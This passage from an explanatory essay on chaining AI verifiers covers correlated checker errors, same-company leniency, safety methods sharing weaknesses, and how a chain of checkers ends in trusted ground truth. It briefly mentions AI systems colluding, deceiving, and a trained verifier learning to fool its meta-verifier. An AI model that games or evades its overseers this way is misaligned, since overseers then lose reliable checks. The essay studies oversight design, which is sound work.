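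Multiplying separately measured success rates assumes that the levels fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same questions, a chain in which every level must succeed has a success rate above pⁿ, because the failures fall on fewer questions. With complete overlap, the rate is p. Shared errors are a problem when a developer adds a checker to catch what another one missed, because both tend to miss the same things.

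Suppose each checker misses 10% of wrong answers. In the last column, half of those misses are errors that every checker makes, such as trusting the film database that lists Colm as the director of the 1961 film.

| Checkers | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

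After the second checker, adding more of the same kind achieves almost nothing.

Models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 questions that a specialised decision model had answered confidently but wrongly. The language models repeated its mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 predicted by the paper's baseline. The paper suggests this may be partly because the wording of some criteria points to one answer while the official label gives another. Checkers can also be biased towards related models. In *RTLReviewBench*, two models judged whether reviewers' explanations were true, and both were up to nine points more lenient towards reviewers from their own company.

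Dung and Mai ask the same question about safety methods in general. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as collusion between systems, or tasks on which checking is no easier than doing. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having weak models supervise strong ones share almost all of these weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than their number suggests. Iterated amplification has only two weaknesses in their table, its cost and the risk that a model generalises badly from its training, but their text says it may also be prone to deception and collusion. The analysis is theoretical and, as they stress, exploratory, so it is more useful for finding questions to ask about a proposed pair of overseers than for measuring risk.

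### Where the recursion ends

If another model checks the verifier, developers still have to decide whether to trust that model. The chain has to end with something they trust for other reasons, and this differs among the studies above. Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier the experts' notes as an answer key, and it then agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. *RTLReviewBench* used a simulator to establish which modules were faulty, and a person checked all 50 explanations that the model judges had labelled as invented defects, confirming 48. For mathematics, Shao and colleagues mention proof assistants such as Lean, which guarantee that a proof is correct if it is written in their formal language.

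The last checker in the chain can handle only small questions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) therefore counts a critique only if it comes with a witness, which is evidence that a verifier can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A critic can also object that an answer is too obscure to check within the budget, so a reasoner can't escape criticism by being hard to follow. For the film question, the first line of the article on the remake could serve as the witness, though a quotation from a mistaken source would also pass the check.

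A jointly trained verifier would need several changes to serve as one level of such a chain. It would have to report each fault as a separate claim with a location, as RLAC's critic does when it gives a sentence number, and its reward would have to depend on whether those faults are real. TANGO's reward for a correct verdict could be multiplied by a meta-verification grade, but experts would first have to grade some analyses. Fresh grades would also be needed as training continued, because the verifier would be training against the meta-verifier and could learn to fool it. The meta-verifier should preferably come from a different model family, so it shares fewer of the verifier's errors.

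Even then, the level above would mostly see the verifier's objections. If the verifier wrongly approves "Leeds", it reports no fault, so a check on reported faults has nothing to examine. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward penalises such approvals during training by comparing the verifier's scores with labels. There are no labels in deployment, so whoever does the final check also has to check a random sample of the approvals.
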